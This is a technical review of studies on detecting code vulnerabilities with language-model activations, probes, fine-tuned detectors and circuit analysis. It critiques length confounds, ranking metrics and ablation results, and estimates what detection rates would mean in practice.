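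The paper also suggests that the gap between ranking and classification explains why language models can discover unknown vulnerabilities even though classifiers do badly. This goes beyond its evidence, because the best-known discoveries come from far larger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can explore a whole project with tools. The eight models here processed one isolated piece of code at a time.

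### Vulnerable, or only unrepaired?

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect edits in general. If it also ranked the older version higher in most pairs from clean-up commits, it would not be specific to vulnerabilities. They did not test this, and the C++ collection of clean-up edits they cite has only 16 examples. Their replications on SVEN and PreciseBugs can't rule out this explanation, because those pairs also come from repairs. Another test could use commits that introduced a vulnerability, where the vulnerable version is the newer one.

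The model has no record of which version came first, so the direction can only pick up traces that repairs leave in the text. The most obvious trace is length. A typical repair in C adds a check like the first two lines here:

```c
if (len > sizeof(buf))
    return -1;
memcpy(buf, src, len);
```

Functions range from a few lines to several hundred, so vulnerable and fixed code differ little in length as groups. Within a pair, however, the vulnerable version is usually shorter because it lacks the check that the fix adds. A detector that measured only length could therefore rank pairs well but classify single functions badly, which is the pattern Melo and colleagues found.

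Melo and colleagues write that the direction survives their correction for length, but they give new figures only for the probe for single samples, not for the ranking. After they removed the effect of length, the probe's peak AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models, practically unchanged. That is reassuring about the probe, but the check mattered more for the ranking, because length was never likely to help much with single samples.

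Two papers disagree about whether the vulnerable or the patched code in DeltaSecommits is longer. Melo and colleagues state that the vulnerable code is 20% longer on average. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, the paper by Melo, Reis and colleagues that introduced the data set, reports that the patched snippets are consistently longer, by an average of 71 to 136 tokens depending on how a model splits text. Its 2,516 pairs cover many languages, so the C pairs could be an exception. But if the 1,618 C pairs belong to that collection and their repairs added nothing on average, the other 900 or so repairs would have to add about 200 tokens each to reach even the 71-token average, and more if the C repairs shortened the code.

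Another result in the same paper also suggests that most patches add code. The models assign a higher total probability to the vulnerable snippet in about 84% of pairs, but a higher probability per token to the patched snippet in about 75%. We would expect this if patches usually add code, because every additional token lowers the total probability. The paper instead attributes the preference for vulnerable code to insecure training data, because the preference barely correlates with the size of the length difference. The 20% figure may have the two versions reversed, or it may be a correct average dominated by a few large deletions, even though most patches make the code longer.

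Averaging over tokens could let text length affect the direction. Many language models give the first token a few very large activation values that hardly depend on the text. These values appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant and fade at the end. If such a value $M$ occurs only at the first token, it contributes $M/n$ to an average over $n$ tokens, so it adds more to a short text than to a long one. If one version is shorter in most pairs, this contribution alone would rank most pairs correctly, along almost the same direction in every layer until the last. Melo and colleagues compute the direction from raw activations, so a few very large values could dominate it. This is a hypothesis, not an established fault in their study, and leaving out the first token before averaging would be an easy way to test it.

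### Repairs that add code and repairs that remove it

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of 67 open models for 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, with no project in both the training and test sets. The patched function is the longer one in 87.5% of their pairs, so always calling the shorter function vulnerable is right that often. This is better than any of their probes and practically the same as the rate that Melo and colleagues report. The data sets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the length rule shows that such a rate is not impressive on its own.

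Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked at how the probes did on different kinds of pair, next to a simple classifier that uses only word statistics:

| Pairs | Number | Probes, range over models | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 72–83% | 64% |
| Patch made the function shorter | 125 | 41–64% | 45% |

In the middle row, where the two versions are about equally long, the median probe still ranks 78% of pairs correctly, 14 points more than the word statistics. Length cannot explain this result, so the signal must come from something in the content of the code.

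The bottom row shows that the direction probably doesn't represent vulnerability itself, since a direction that did should work however the programmer made the repair. When the repair removed code, the median probe ranked 55% of pairs correctly, which is within the range of chance for only 125 pairs. If the probes measured only length, they would have got nearly all of these pairs wrong, so two influences may be cancelling each other out. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the signal depends on code that patches add.

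Added code can still be relevant to security. In C, the vulnerability is very often a missing check, so a probe that responds to checks will correctly identify many memory flaws. It would also rate code as safer for having a useless check, and miss a repair that deletes a dangerous function call. Cichoń and Dmitruk fitted their probes to the labels, whereas Melo and colleagues used a simple difference of averages, so the two signals may differ. Nobody has published how often Melo and colleagues' direction ranks vulnerable code above its fix when the fix removes code, though their existing data would probably be enough to calculate this.

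The distinction matters for code review, the use that Melo and colleagues propose. A proposed change always comes with the earlier version of the code, so a tool could compute activations for both versions and warn the reviewer if the change moves the code towards the vulnerable side. They also note the risk of misuse, since the same ranking could make it easier to choose which code to inspect for flaws. However, they measured the ranking rate only on pairs in which one version had a security flaw. Most changes have nothing to do with security, and if the direction mainly tracks added code, the tool might warn about harmless deletions. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) at least tests ranking on 147 real vulnerabilities that were not used to train the probe.

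### What fine-tuned detectors learn

Instead of probing an unchanged model, a researcher can fine-tune it on labelled code to detect vulnerabilities. The model might then learn what causes vulnerabilities, or only which kinds of code tend to have them. In *The Semantic Trap*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which it learns. They fine-tuned five open-weight models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones.

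One of their examples is CVE-2015-0243, a flaw in the database system PostgreSQL. A function collects data piece by piece in a buffer but does not update the amount still to come, so it can write past the end of the buffer. The fix adds one line, `len -= res;`. Their fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B classifies the function as vulnerable both with and without that line.

Huang and colleagues built two data sets around the same 24,758 vulnerable functions. In one, the safe examples are the repaired versions. In the other, they are unrelated functions. They trained a detector on each data set and tested it on both:

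| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Accuracy | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 79–82% | 80–84% | 20–22% |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 56–57% | 90–97% | 87–94% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 54–59% | 62–77% | 55–64% |
| Repaired | Unrelated | 50–53% | 66–80% | 69–80% |

About 56% of the functions in these data sets are labelled "vulnerable", so a detector that flagged everything would be 56% accurate. The detectors trained on unrelated functions do no better than that when the safe examples are repaired versions of vulnerable functions. They had evidently learned what code around vulnerabilities looks like, and a repair leaves most of that code in place. This was predictable, since nothing in their training required them to distinguish a function from its repaired version. But it does show that a detector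 can reach 80% accuracy on an ordinary test while being almost unable to recognise a repair.

Training on repaired versions removes this shortcut, but accuracy stays close to that of flagging every function. What these detectors learn is little help in judging a single function. On the test with unrelated safe code, they flag vulnerable and safe functions about equally often. This fits the bell-curve example, where the large differences between functions hide a small shift within each pair.

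The third row may understate what training on pairs can do. In that experiment, Huang and colleagues did not keep both versions of a function in the same split, so a detector could be tested on a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label. They corrected this in a later experiment and grouped the pairs by similarity. Accuracy was between 52% and 55% for the most similar pairs and between 58% and 65% for pairs with larger edits, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors respond to the size of the textual difference. Larger edits also leave other traces, such as differences in length, so the improvement doesn't show that the detectors understood the flaw better.

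The detectors trained on unrelated code also reacted to changes that do not affect what a program does, such as new names, additional comments or code that can never run. On out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), these changes reduced the share of vulnerable functions that the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder flagged from 92% to 70%, and the share of repaired functions it flagged from 86% to 67%. The detector was about as bad as before at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones, although Huang and colleagues present the first drop as a loss of sensitivity to vulnerabilities.

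Mislabeled data probably explains some of the failure. Huang and colleagues combined three collections whose labels come from commits, and they accepted collections in which only a little more than half the labels might be correct. In pairs like the zstd functions that only gained debugging output, neither version has a flaw. Huang and colleagues also asked the models for a verdict in one sentence, without any reasoning. They suspect that the transformer architecture is part of the problem and expect larger models to give similar results, but they tested none with more than 8 billion parameters.

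## Probes compared with the model's own verdict

Huang and colleagues changed the models' weights to get better verdicts and gained little. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so a researcher can compare what the probe finds in the model's activations with what the model answers when asked whether the code is vulnerable. Ivan Wiryadi made this comparison for Python in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. Wiryadi intends the probe for teams whose coding agent runs on a closed commercial model. They can't read that model's activations, but they can have an open-weight model review the agent's code and read the reviewer's activations instead.

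### Five reviewers and 147 Python flaws

Wiryadi used five open-weight models of 7 to 33 billion parameters as reviewers and trained one linear probe for each model on Python functions from SVEN. The functions cover SQL injection, command injection (CWE-78), path traversal (CWE-22) and cross-site scripting (CWE-79). In path traversal, a crafted file name reaches files outside the intended folder, and in cross-site scripting, a visitor's input runs as a script in someone else's browser. In all four types of flaw, as in `find_user`, the program passes on input without making it safe.

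The test used 234 Python vulnerabilities from PatchEval, none of which had any of these four types among its labels. In 147 of them the repair changed a single function, so there is exactly one vulnerable version to compare with one fixed version. For the comparison, Wiryadi asked each model whether the function contained a vulnerability, with three kinds of prompt: without examples, with a few worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step first (chain of thought). The model's probability for YES relative to NO then served as its score. These are the pair-ranking rates, rounded to whole percentages:

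| Reviewer | No examples | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 49% | 46% | 53% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49% | 57% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 49% | 56% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44% | 45% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 34% | 35% | 45% | 61% |

The probe is ahead in every row, and it does significantly better than guessing for all five models. Its lead is statistically significant over the prompt without examples for three models, over worked examples for four, and over chain of thought only for DeepSeek-Coder. With 147 pairs, each rate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the probe's leads of 3 to 14 points over chain of thought on the other four models could be partly due to chance.

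Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder gave the fixed version the higher probability of being vulnerable in about two thirds of pairs. Reversing its answers would give a rate of 66%, higher than the probe's 61%, so its output does carry information about the repair, but with the wrong sign. The 66% comes from a smaller set because the model gave no verdict in 16% of cases. The probe significantly beat chain of thought only on this model, which handled the question worst.

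Code length may be one reason models rank fixed code as more vulnerable than the original. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small code models on PrimeVul, and all four ranked fewer than half of the test pairs correctly. The paper then took 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer and added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer by the same margin. The detectors ranked 12 to 28% of these pairs correctly before the change and 59 to 91% after it, although the comments had no effect on the flaw. It is untested whether a prompted model such as DeepSeek-Coder 33B reacts to length in the same way.

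### Written verdicts rarely change after a repair

Wiryadi scored the prompted models by probability because their written answers were nearly useless for ranking. When prompted without examples, the models wrote the same word for the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code in 90 to 97% of pairs. The range was 86 to 93% when the prompts included examples and 72 to 86% with chain of thought. Depending on the model and prompt, they wrote YES for the vulnerable version and NO for the fixed one in 1 to 13% of pairs.

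Much stronger models do this too. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked 68 models for a verdict on pairs of C and C++ functions, three times per function, and took the majority answer. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 27% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 18% | 25% | 4% |
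| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 24% | 21% | 11% |

Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, gets more pairs right than the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom changes its verdict after a repair, but when it does, it is right about nine times in ten, compared with less than two times in three for Qwen3-8B (last column).

Giving the original and repaired versions of a function the same verdict isn't always a mistake. A function that needed repair often does something risky, and the repaired version may have another flaw or be safe only because of code elsewhere. When a model is asked about one function at a time, its verdict also depends on how readily it labels code vulnerable, and Cichoń and Dmitruk show that this tendency accounts for most of the difference in F1 between models.

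They scored six open-weight models on 1,000 pairs. The written answers ranked 50 to 57% of pairs correctly, counting identical verdicts as half right, and the probability of "yes" ranked 45 to 55% correctly. Linear probes ranked 81 to 82% correctly. They also tried an activation oracle, an adapter that trains a model to answer questions in words about activations it is given. It ranked only 43 to 52% correctly, but it received activations from just the last fifty tokens of each function, and the repair may have been earlier in the function.

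### A trained probe against an untrained answer

Some of the gap between the probe and the prompted model exists because the probe was trained on hundreds of labelled functions, while the prompted model was given a handful of examples at most. The gap by itself therefore doesn't show that the models recognize the flaws and fail to report them.

Adding a classifier trained on the same labels but without activations makes the comparison fairer. On Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of similar length, a classifier using only word statistics ranks 64% of pairs correctly, which also beats the model's own answer. Only the probe's 14-point lead over this classifier is evidence of something the model has computed. Wiryadi reports neither a word-statistics classifier nor a length-based rule, so we can't tell how much of the 61 to 67% depends on the reviewer model.

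The probe's lead also depends on how much the model reasons before answering. Lbath and Amini compared their probe with VulTriage, a detector that calls the model three times and lets it reason about known flaw types and data flow. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest of their three models, the two were nearly equal, with 60.0% accuracy for the probe and 59.2% for VulTriage. On the two smaller models, the probe was more than 5 points ahead. Wiryadi also found that chain of thought narrowed the gap for four of the five reviewers. A probe seems to recover some of what a capable model would work out if it reasoned first. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe took 1.3 seconds per function, compared with about six minutes for VulTriage, and cost about a tenth as much.

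This probe uses more context than Wiryadi's. The prompt includes a description of what attackers can control in that part of the program, warnings from a conventional code scanner and a list of the places that call the function. Removing everything but the function lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the probe's learned weighting of tokens with a plain average lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that the useful evidence is concentrated in a few tokens.

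### Conflicting results on C

In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, performance was at chance on types of flaw found mainly in C and C++. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the number of samples or the type of flaw was responsible. This result appears to contradict that of Melo and colleagues, whose vulnerability direction ranks 86 to 87% of pairs correctly on the C part of SVEN, the same dataset Wiryadi trained on.

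The two results may measure different things, so both could be true of the same activations. Wiryadi does not state whether "at chance" refers to ranking pairs or classifying single functions, but chose each probe's settings by AUROC on single functions. On that measure, Melo and colleagues reached only about 0.65 on C, and would have been near 0.53 with the last token alone, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in a small sample.

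The fitting method may matter as well. SVEN has 423 C pairs across six types of flaw, or about 70 per type, and each activation vector has thousands of numbers. A probe fitted to individual labels has to find weights that work despite the large differences between functions. The difference of averages avoids this problem, because

$$\bar v - \bar s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - s_i)$$

and whatever the two versions of a function have in common cancels within each pair. That is a considerable advantage when examples are few. The probes of Cichoń and Dmitruk also learned from individual labels and still ranked C pairs well, but they had 1,000 pairs.

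A third possible explanation is how the probes combine tokens. Both studies with high rates on C average the activations over all tokens. Wiryadi's best Python probes instead take the maximum of each activation across the function's tokens, either directly or after smoothing. An average may carry information about length, for example if the first token has a large constant value that longer text dilutes. If the high rates on C come partly from this information, taking the maximum would remove it. This is only a guess, since Wiryadi's search also covered averages and the paper doesn't describe the settings of the C runs.

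None of this explains why the Python rates are so much lower than 87%. Much of the gap is probably due to the harder test. On 169 vulnerabilities whose types did overlap with the training data, Wiryadi's probes ranked 64.5% to 79.8% correctly, although this set also includes repairs that changed several functions. The vulnerability direction also carried over least well where injection was involved, and Wiryadi's four training types are all injection flaws or closely related to them. Running the same probe on equal numbers of Python and C pairs, and comparing it with a rule that uses only length, would resolve most of the disagreement.

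### Predicting a flaw before the code exists

All of these probes read finished code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. To study typing errors, they took programming tasks in five languages and altered the prompts one token at a time. Each task had one test for whether the code works and another for whether it is secure. They made 18 variants of each token by changing one letter, changing three letters or swapping in a similar token. They used CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B with random sampling switched off, so if the program changed, the typo was almost always the cause.

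In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. With the original description, its program checked that every file would end up inside that folder. When "otherwise," was changed to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Overall, such changes did more harm than good, and typos in the middle of the prompt did the most harm.

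For each model, language and type of flaw, Sternfeld and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the altered prompts and used it to predict, for the rest, whether the resulting program would both work and be secure. The average AUROC was about 0.70. It was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, such as SQL or command injection, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, such as a weak algorithm or a predictable salt. They suggest that a function's outline, including whether it checks its input, is determined early, while a single word such as the name of an algorithm is determined only when the model writes it. If that is right, probes that read activations while the model writes the code should do better on insecure defaults. They propose this test but have not run it.

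These figures call for caution because the probes predict whether code is both working and secure, so they could succeed by recognising prompts that lead to broken programs. Probes that predicted only whether the program would work showed nearly the same pattern, scoring 0.731 and 0.675 for the two groups. The test prompts also used the training tasks, with different typos, so a probe could learn which parts of a particular prompt are sensitive to typos without being useful on a new task. Sternfeld and colleagues formed the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing which types scored high, so the difference between the groups looks more certain than it is.

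Still, a warning at this stage would require almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. A coding tool could respond to a bad score by adding an explicit security instruction or by checking the finished program more thoroughly.

### From a signal to a detector

How useful would a signal of this strength be for scanning a whole project? Take the bell curves from the C results, with an AUROC of 0.65. The average vulnerable function then scores 0.545 standard deviations higher than the average safe one. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, and the team accepts false alarms on 10% of the safe functions. The cut-off has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the safe average, and the share of flaws that exceed it is

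$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 0.545) \approx 0.23$$

The tool catches about 23 flaws and raises about 990 false alarms, so one alarm in 44 is real. Checking the same number of functions at random would find about 10 flaws. Moving the cut-off doesn't help much:

| Safe functions flagged | Flaws caught | False alarms | Alarms per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 99 | 27 |
| 10% | 23 | 990 | 44 |
| 62% | 80 | 6,100 | 77 |

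Lbath and Amini's best single-model probe flags 40% of the fixed functions in PrimeVul and about 60% of the vulnerable ones. In the imaginary project, it would find about 60 flaws and raise 3,960 false alarms. Wiryadi's best AUROC on single functions is 0.846, for Python flaws of familiar types. A detector with that AUROC would catch 56 flaws at a 10% false-alarm rate, with 990 false alarms. To catch 80 flaws with 80 false alarms, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99.

 

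The 1% share of vulnerable functions is only a round figure. In PrimeVul's test set, 695 of 25,911 functions (2.7%) are vulnerable. At that share, one alarm in 17 would be real at the 10% setting.

The calculation also assumes that ordinary safe functions score like repaired ones, which is doubtful. Longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable across a project. Bian and colleagues found that 9.38% of the longest fifth of functions in PrimeVul's training set are vulnerable, compared with 0.27% of the shortest fifth. Within a pair, though, the longer version is usually the repaired one, since the repair made the function longer in 81.1% of the training pairs. A probe that learned from pairs to treat longer functions as safer would therefore skew scores the wrong way in a scan of a whole project. The opposite lesson, learned from whole projects, would make a detector rank pairs backwards,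 as the four fine-tuned models did. Bian and colleagues reduced the problem by training their detector to rank the two versions at the same nominal length, which brought its pair-ranking rate to 59.4%.

*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide where to cut a model off before fine-tuning. The probes predict how complex the code is, for instance how many independent paths run through it, and the layer where they do this best shows where to cut. LPASS removed 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of the 18 in Gemma 2B this way, with little or no loss of accuracy. It reports 86.9% accuracy at identifying the type of flaw in C and C++ code, but that figure comes from the fine-tuned models, so it isn't evidence that probes can detect vulnerabilities. The labels behind it are also questionable. PrimeVul has about 7,000 vulnerable functions, but LPASS takes 162,887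 samples with a flaw type from it, so most of these must be functions that PrimeVul labels benign.

### Reviewing changes instead of functions

Code review, the use that Melo and colleagues propose, avoids part of this problem. A tool can subtract the earlier version's score from the new one, which cancels most of what makes scores differ between functions. The sign and size of the difference can then help reviewers decide which changes need attention.

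The same kind of calculation gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes introduce a flaw, each one the reverse of a typical repair. Suppose also that harmless changes move the score up as often as down, with the same spread. A pair-ranking rate of 87% means that the average shift is 1.13 times the spread, so at a 10% false-alarm rate the tool catches

$$1 - \Phi(1.28 - 1.13) \approx 0.44$$

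of the flaws, or 44 instead of 23, with the same 990 false alarms. At 64%, the middle of Wiryadi's range for unfamiliar types in Python, it would catch only 18. The case for code review therefore rests on the high rates for C, and on harmless changes not moving the score in a consistent direction. The second assumption would fail if the probe mainly responds to added code.

Review has practical advantages that don't depend on these numbers. Someone will read the change anyway, so a false alarm adds only a few minutes of extra attention. The tool also needs no fixed cut-off, because it can sort the day's changes by how far each one moved towards the vulnerable side, and reviewers can start at the top. Wiryadi suggests a similar check, which would run whenever a coding agent writes a file and mark changes for a second look. Lbath and Amini plan to pass only high-scoring functions to slower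 agents that reason about the code and try to prove the flaw.

A new function, however, has no earlier version to compare it with, and coding agents write many new functions. Melo and colleagues suggest comparing such code with a calibrated set of other samples, but this brings back much of the variation between functions that the subtraction removed. A change elsewhere in the code can also make a function vulnerable. If `find_user` has only ever received names from a fixed list, and a change in another file starts passing it whatever a visitor types, its score stays the same because its text hasn't changed. The tool would have to detect the problem in the code that calls `find_user`.

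## The components Gemma 2 2B uses to call code vulnerable

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq and colleagues try to trace how Gemma 2 2B gets from a function's code to a verdict on whether it is vulnerable, which neither the verdict itself nor a probe of the model's activations shows. The researchers took 472 C and C++ functions, covering nine types of flaw, from Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul data set. They then looked for the attention heads, neurons and layers that determine whether the model calls a function vulnerable.

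Researchers conclude that Gemma 2 2B mainly detects signs of safety. Certain attention heads respond to safe patterns such as a bounds check, and when they detect none, the model outputs "vulnerable". Such a detector would raise false alarms on safe code written in an unfamiliar style, and it would miss flaws that an attacker had surrounded with useless checks.

### Heads, neurons and a traced circuit

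For each attention head, Al Atiiq and colleagues measured how concentrated its attention was. They used the largest weight the head gives to any token and the entropy of its weights, which is high when the head spreads its attention over many tokens. They then compared functions that the model had correctly called vulnerable with functions it had correctly called safe. A negative score means that the head's attention is more concentrated on the safe ones. The five heads with the strongest scores were:

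| Head | Score | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 2 | −0.49 | Recognises safety syntax |
| Layer 2, head 2 | −0.42 | Finds safety checks by keyword |
| Layer 21, head 5 | −0.41 | Validates safety from meaning |
| Layer 7, head 6 | −0.41 | Focuses on boundary conditions |
| Layer 0, head 2 | −0.41 | Initial focus on tokens |

All five scores are negative, which is the main evidence for "safety detectors". In the published plot for layer 5, head 2, attention peaks sharply on a few tokens of safe code and stays flat on vulnerable code. The roles in the last column are hypotheses.

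Al Atiiq and colleagues searched layers 6, 7, 10 and 11 for neurons that are more active on vulnerable code than on safe code, and found the most selective ones in layer 7.

They also used Circuit Tracer, an open-source tool that approximates each MLP with sparse features, much like those of an SAE. The tool estimates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, and graphs these effects from the input tokens to the output. For one function with an out-of-bounds write, 1,597 (16.1%) of the 9,944 nodes they examined were active. The count fell from 414 in layer 0 to 19 in layer 25. They conclude from this that the model detects vulnerabilities with a sparse circuit that uses only 16% of its capacity.

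That conclusion doesn't follow from one graph. The percentage describes a single function, and the 9,944 nodes are features chosen for the analysis, not a measure of the model's capacity. Training makes these features sparse on any text, so a graph for a date formatter might look just as sparse. The fall towards layer 25 is also expected in a graph of what affects the answer, because the answer comes from the last token's vector and information at earlier tokens has progressively fewer layers left to reach it.

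Circuit tracing of this kind also takes the attention patterns as given. It can show what a head passes on, but not why the head attends to a bounds check. The claim about safe patterns therefore depends on the head scores and on experiments that disable parts of the model.

### What the ablations changed

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still called vulnerable | Safe functions still called safe |
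|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 selective neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Layer 0, head 2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The first row is 100% because Al Atiiq and colleagues used only functions that the model had classified correctly. They may have used 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, since those counts reproduce every percentage in the table, and the overall accuracies published alongside them, to within a tenth of a point. For example, 5 of 83 is 6.0%, and 144 of 222 is 64.9%.

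If these 305 functions were all the ones the model got right, its accuracy on the full set was about 65%. If half of the 472 functions were also vulnerable, the model caught 83 of 236 vulnerable functions, or about 35%, and wrongly flagged 14 of 236 safe ones, or 6%. The true figures could differ if either assumption is wrong. But if these are roughly right, the ablations covered only about a third of the vulnerable functions, the ones the model caught, and can't explain why it missed the rest.

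Testing only functions that the model classified correctly also exaggerates the effect of any disturbance on accuracy. Suppose an ablation simply reverses a random 20% of the answers. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 80% on the selected functions, but only from 65% to 59% on all 472, because some of the reversals would correct mistakes.

This also means that the true label and the model's original answer are identical for every function in the test. The test therefore cannot distinguish an ablation that removes the model's ability to recognise flaws from one that removes its tendency to answer "vulnerable", whatever the reason for that answer.

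The paper's most striking result comes from removing layer 11, which Al Atiiq and colleagues describe as effectively blinding the model to vulnerabilities. A model that couldn't detect vulnerabilities should call vulnerable and safe functions "vulnerable" about equally often. Without layer 11, the model still calls 5 of the 83 vulnerable functions vulnerable, but by the same arithmetic it gets 78 of the 222 safe ones wrong. If it gave one of the two answers each time, it now flags safe code at almost six times the rate of vulnerable code. Removing layer 7 has a similar effect, with 19% of vulnerable and 37% of safe functions flagged. The model can apparently still partly tell the two groups apart, but now tends to reverse the labels. Alternatively, the damaged model may often give no usable answer and have this scored as an error. Neither explanation fits the proposed role of layer 11, which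 is to collect the evidence for a flaw and signal that one is present.

The evidence is stronger for the 20 neurons, which make up about 0.2% of the layer. Disabling them halves the number of flaws the model finds but leaves its verdict unchanged on 94.1% of the safe functions. General damage to the model would probably have hurt both groups. But the table doesn't show the effect of disabling 20 other neurons. That comparison matters because Tahimic and Cheng found that removing even an unrelated direction from the same model broke some working programs. The table also lists only 4 of the 26 layers, so it doesn't show whether disabling layer 8 or layer 14 would do as much harm.

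### The safety-detector claim makes a prediction that fails

If the model answers "vulnerable" when certain heads detect no sign of safety, then disabling those heads should make it answer "vulnerable" for safe functions as well as vulnerable ones.

The ablation table includes one of the five supposed safety detectors, layer 0, head 2, and the result is the opposite of what a safety detector should produce. Disabling the head lowers the share of vulnerable functions called vulnerable from 100% to 61.5%, while 95.1% of safe functions keep their verdict. This is the paper's most direct test of its main claim, and the result goes against it, though the test isn't quite decisive. A head whose attention is spread out still adds something to the residual stream, so disabling it is different from leaving it on when it has nothing to detect. Layer 0 is also an odd place for a safety detector, since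 its only input is the raw tokens.

Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the model's default answer in two incompatible ways. They say the heads show that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it detects no familiar safe pattern, but they interpret the ablations as showing that it defaults to "safe" unless later layers signal a flaw. They even use the first claim to explain the second. The 20 neurons fit the second account better, because they are active on vulnerable code and the model detects fewer flaws without them.

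A neuron in layer 7 could be active by default, and a head in layer 5 could suppress it when the code contains a bounds check. The neuron would then look like a vulnerability detector, although it only responds to the absence of a check. To test this, a researcher could run the model on a vulnerable function, replace the output of layer 5, head 2 with its output on the repaired version, and see whether the neurons in layer 7 become less active.

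### Layer 14 and the place of the decision

In another experiment, Al Atiiq and colleagues averaged the activations of safe functions at a given layer and injected the average into runs on vulnerable functions. They call this activation patching, but injecting an average with adjustable strength is closer to steering. Injections in layers 0 to 9 changed fewer than 20% of the answers from "vulnerable" to "safe". The share peaked at just over 45% at layer 14, and stronger injections also worked best nearby, in layers 12 to 16. Changing answers from "safe" to "vulnerable" took considerably stronger injections, which they attribute to a built-in bias toward answering "safe".

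A simpler explanation may be that the two injected vectors are nearly the same. The average activation of safe functions consists mostly of what all functions have in common, and in the models that Shan and colleagues studied, it differed only slightly from the vulnerable average in the deeper layers. If Gemma 2 2B is similar, both vectors push the model in nearly the same direction. A shared push towards "safe" would easily change answers from "vulnerable" to "safe" but have difficulty changing them back, which matches the observed results. Injecting only the difference between the two averages would remove the shared part, and injecting the vulnerable average into vulnerable functions would show the shared part's effect.

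Steering often works best in the middle layers, whatever the topic, because a change in an early layer can fade or be overwritten and a change in a late layer has little computation left to influence. So the peak at layer 14 also doesn't show that the model determines whether code is vulnerable at that layer.

The paper locates the decision in layers 10 and 11 based on its ablations, but in layers 20 to 25 based on its traced graph. These could be stages of one process, but the paper doesn't connect them. The graph also has fewer active features between layers 6 and 19, the same range where ablation and injection have their largest reported effects. Both findings can be true because a few features can matter more than many, so the number of active features is a poor guide to where the important computation happens.

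The results for individual types of flaw have similar problems. Out-of-bounds writes differ most from safe code in layer 2, by 1.99 standard deviations, and the difference then fades quickly. Double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, still differ by 1.10 standard deviations in layer 14. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that the model recognises out-of-bounds writes from local syntax but needs deeper layers to follow the state of a variable for double frees. They also report 70% higher activation for concurrency flaws than for memory flaws and infer that race conditions take more computation, but they had only nine concurrency samples. They describe the activation for memory flaws as relatively low in the text but as significantly higher than for other categories in a figure caption.

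### Length could produce the head scores

Under the bell-curve assumption from the ranking example, a difference of 1.99 standard deviations would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92. No probe for single C functions comes near that, and the model has done very little processing by layer 2. Such a large difference so early suggests a superficial cue, and length is the obvious candidate.

Length matters especially for the head scores because attention weights always add up to 1. If a head gives token $i$ a raw score $s_i$, the weight of that token is

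$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a head detects a bounds check and scores one of its tokens 5 points above every other token in the function. In a function of 100 tokens, that token receives 60% of the attention. In a function of 1,000 tokens, it receives 13%, because it shares the total with 999 other tokens instead of 99. The head has detected the check equally well in both functions, but its attention looks more diffuse in the longer one.

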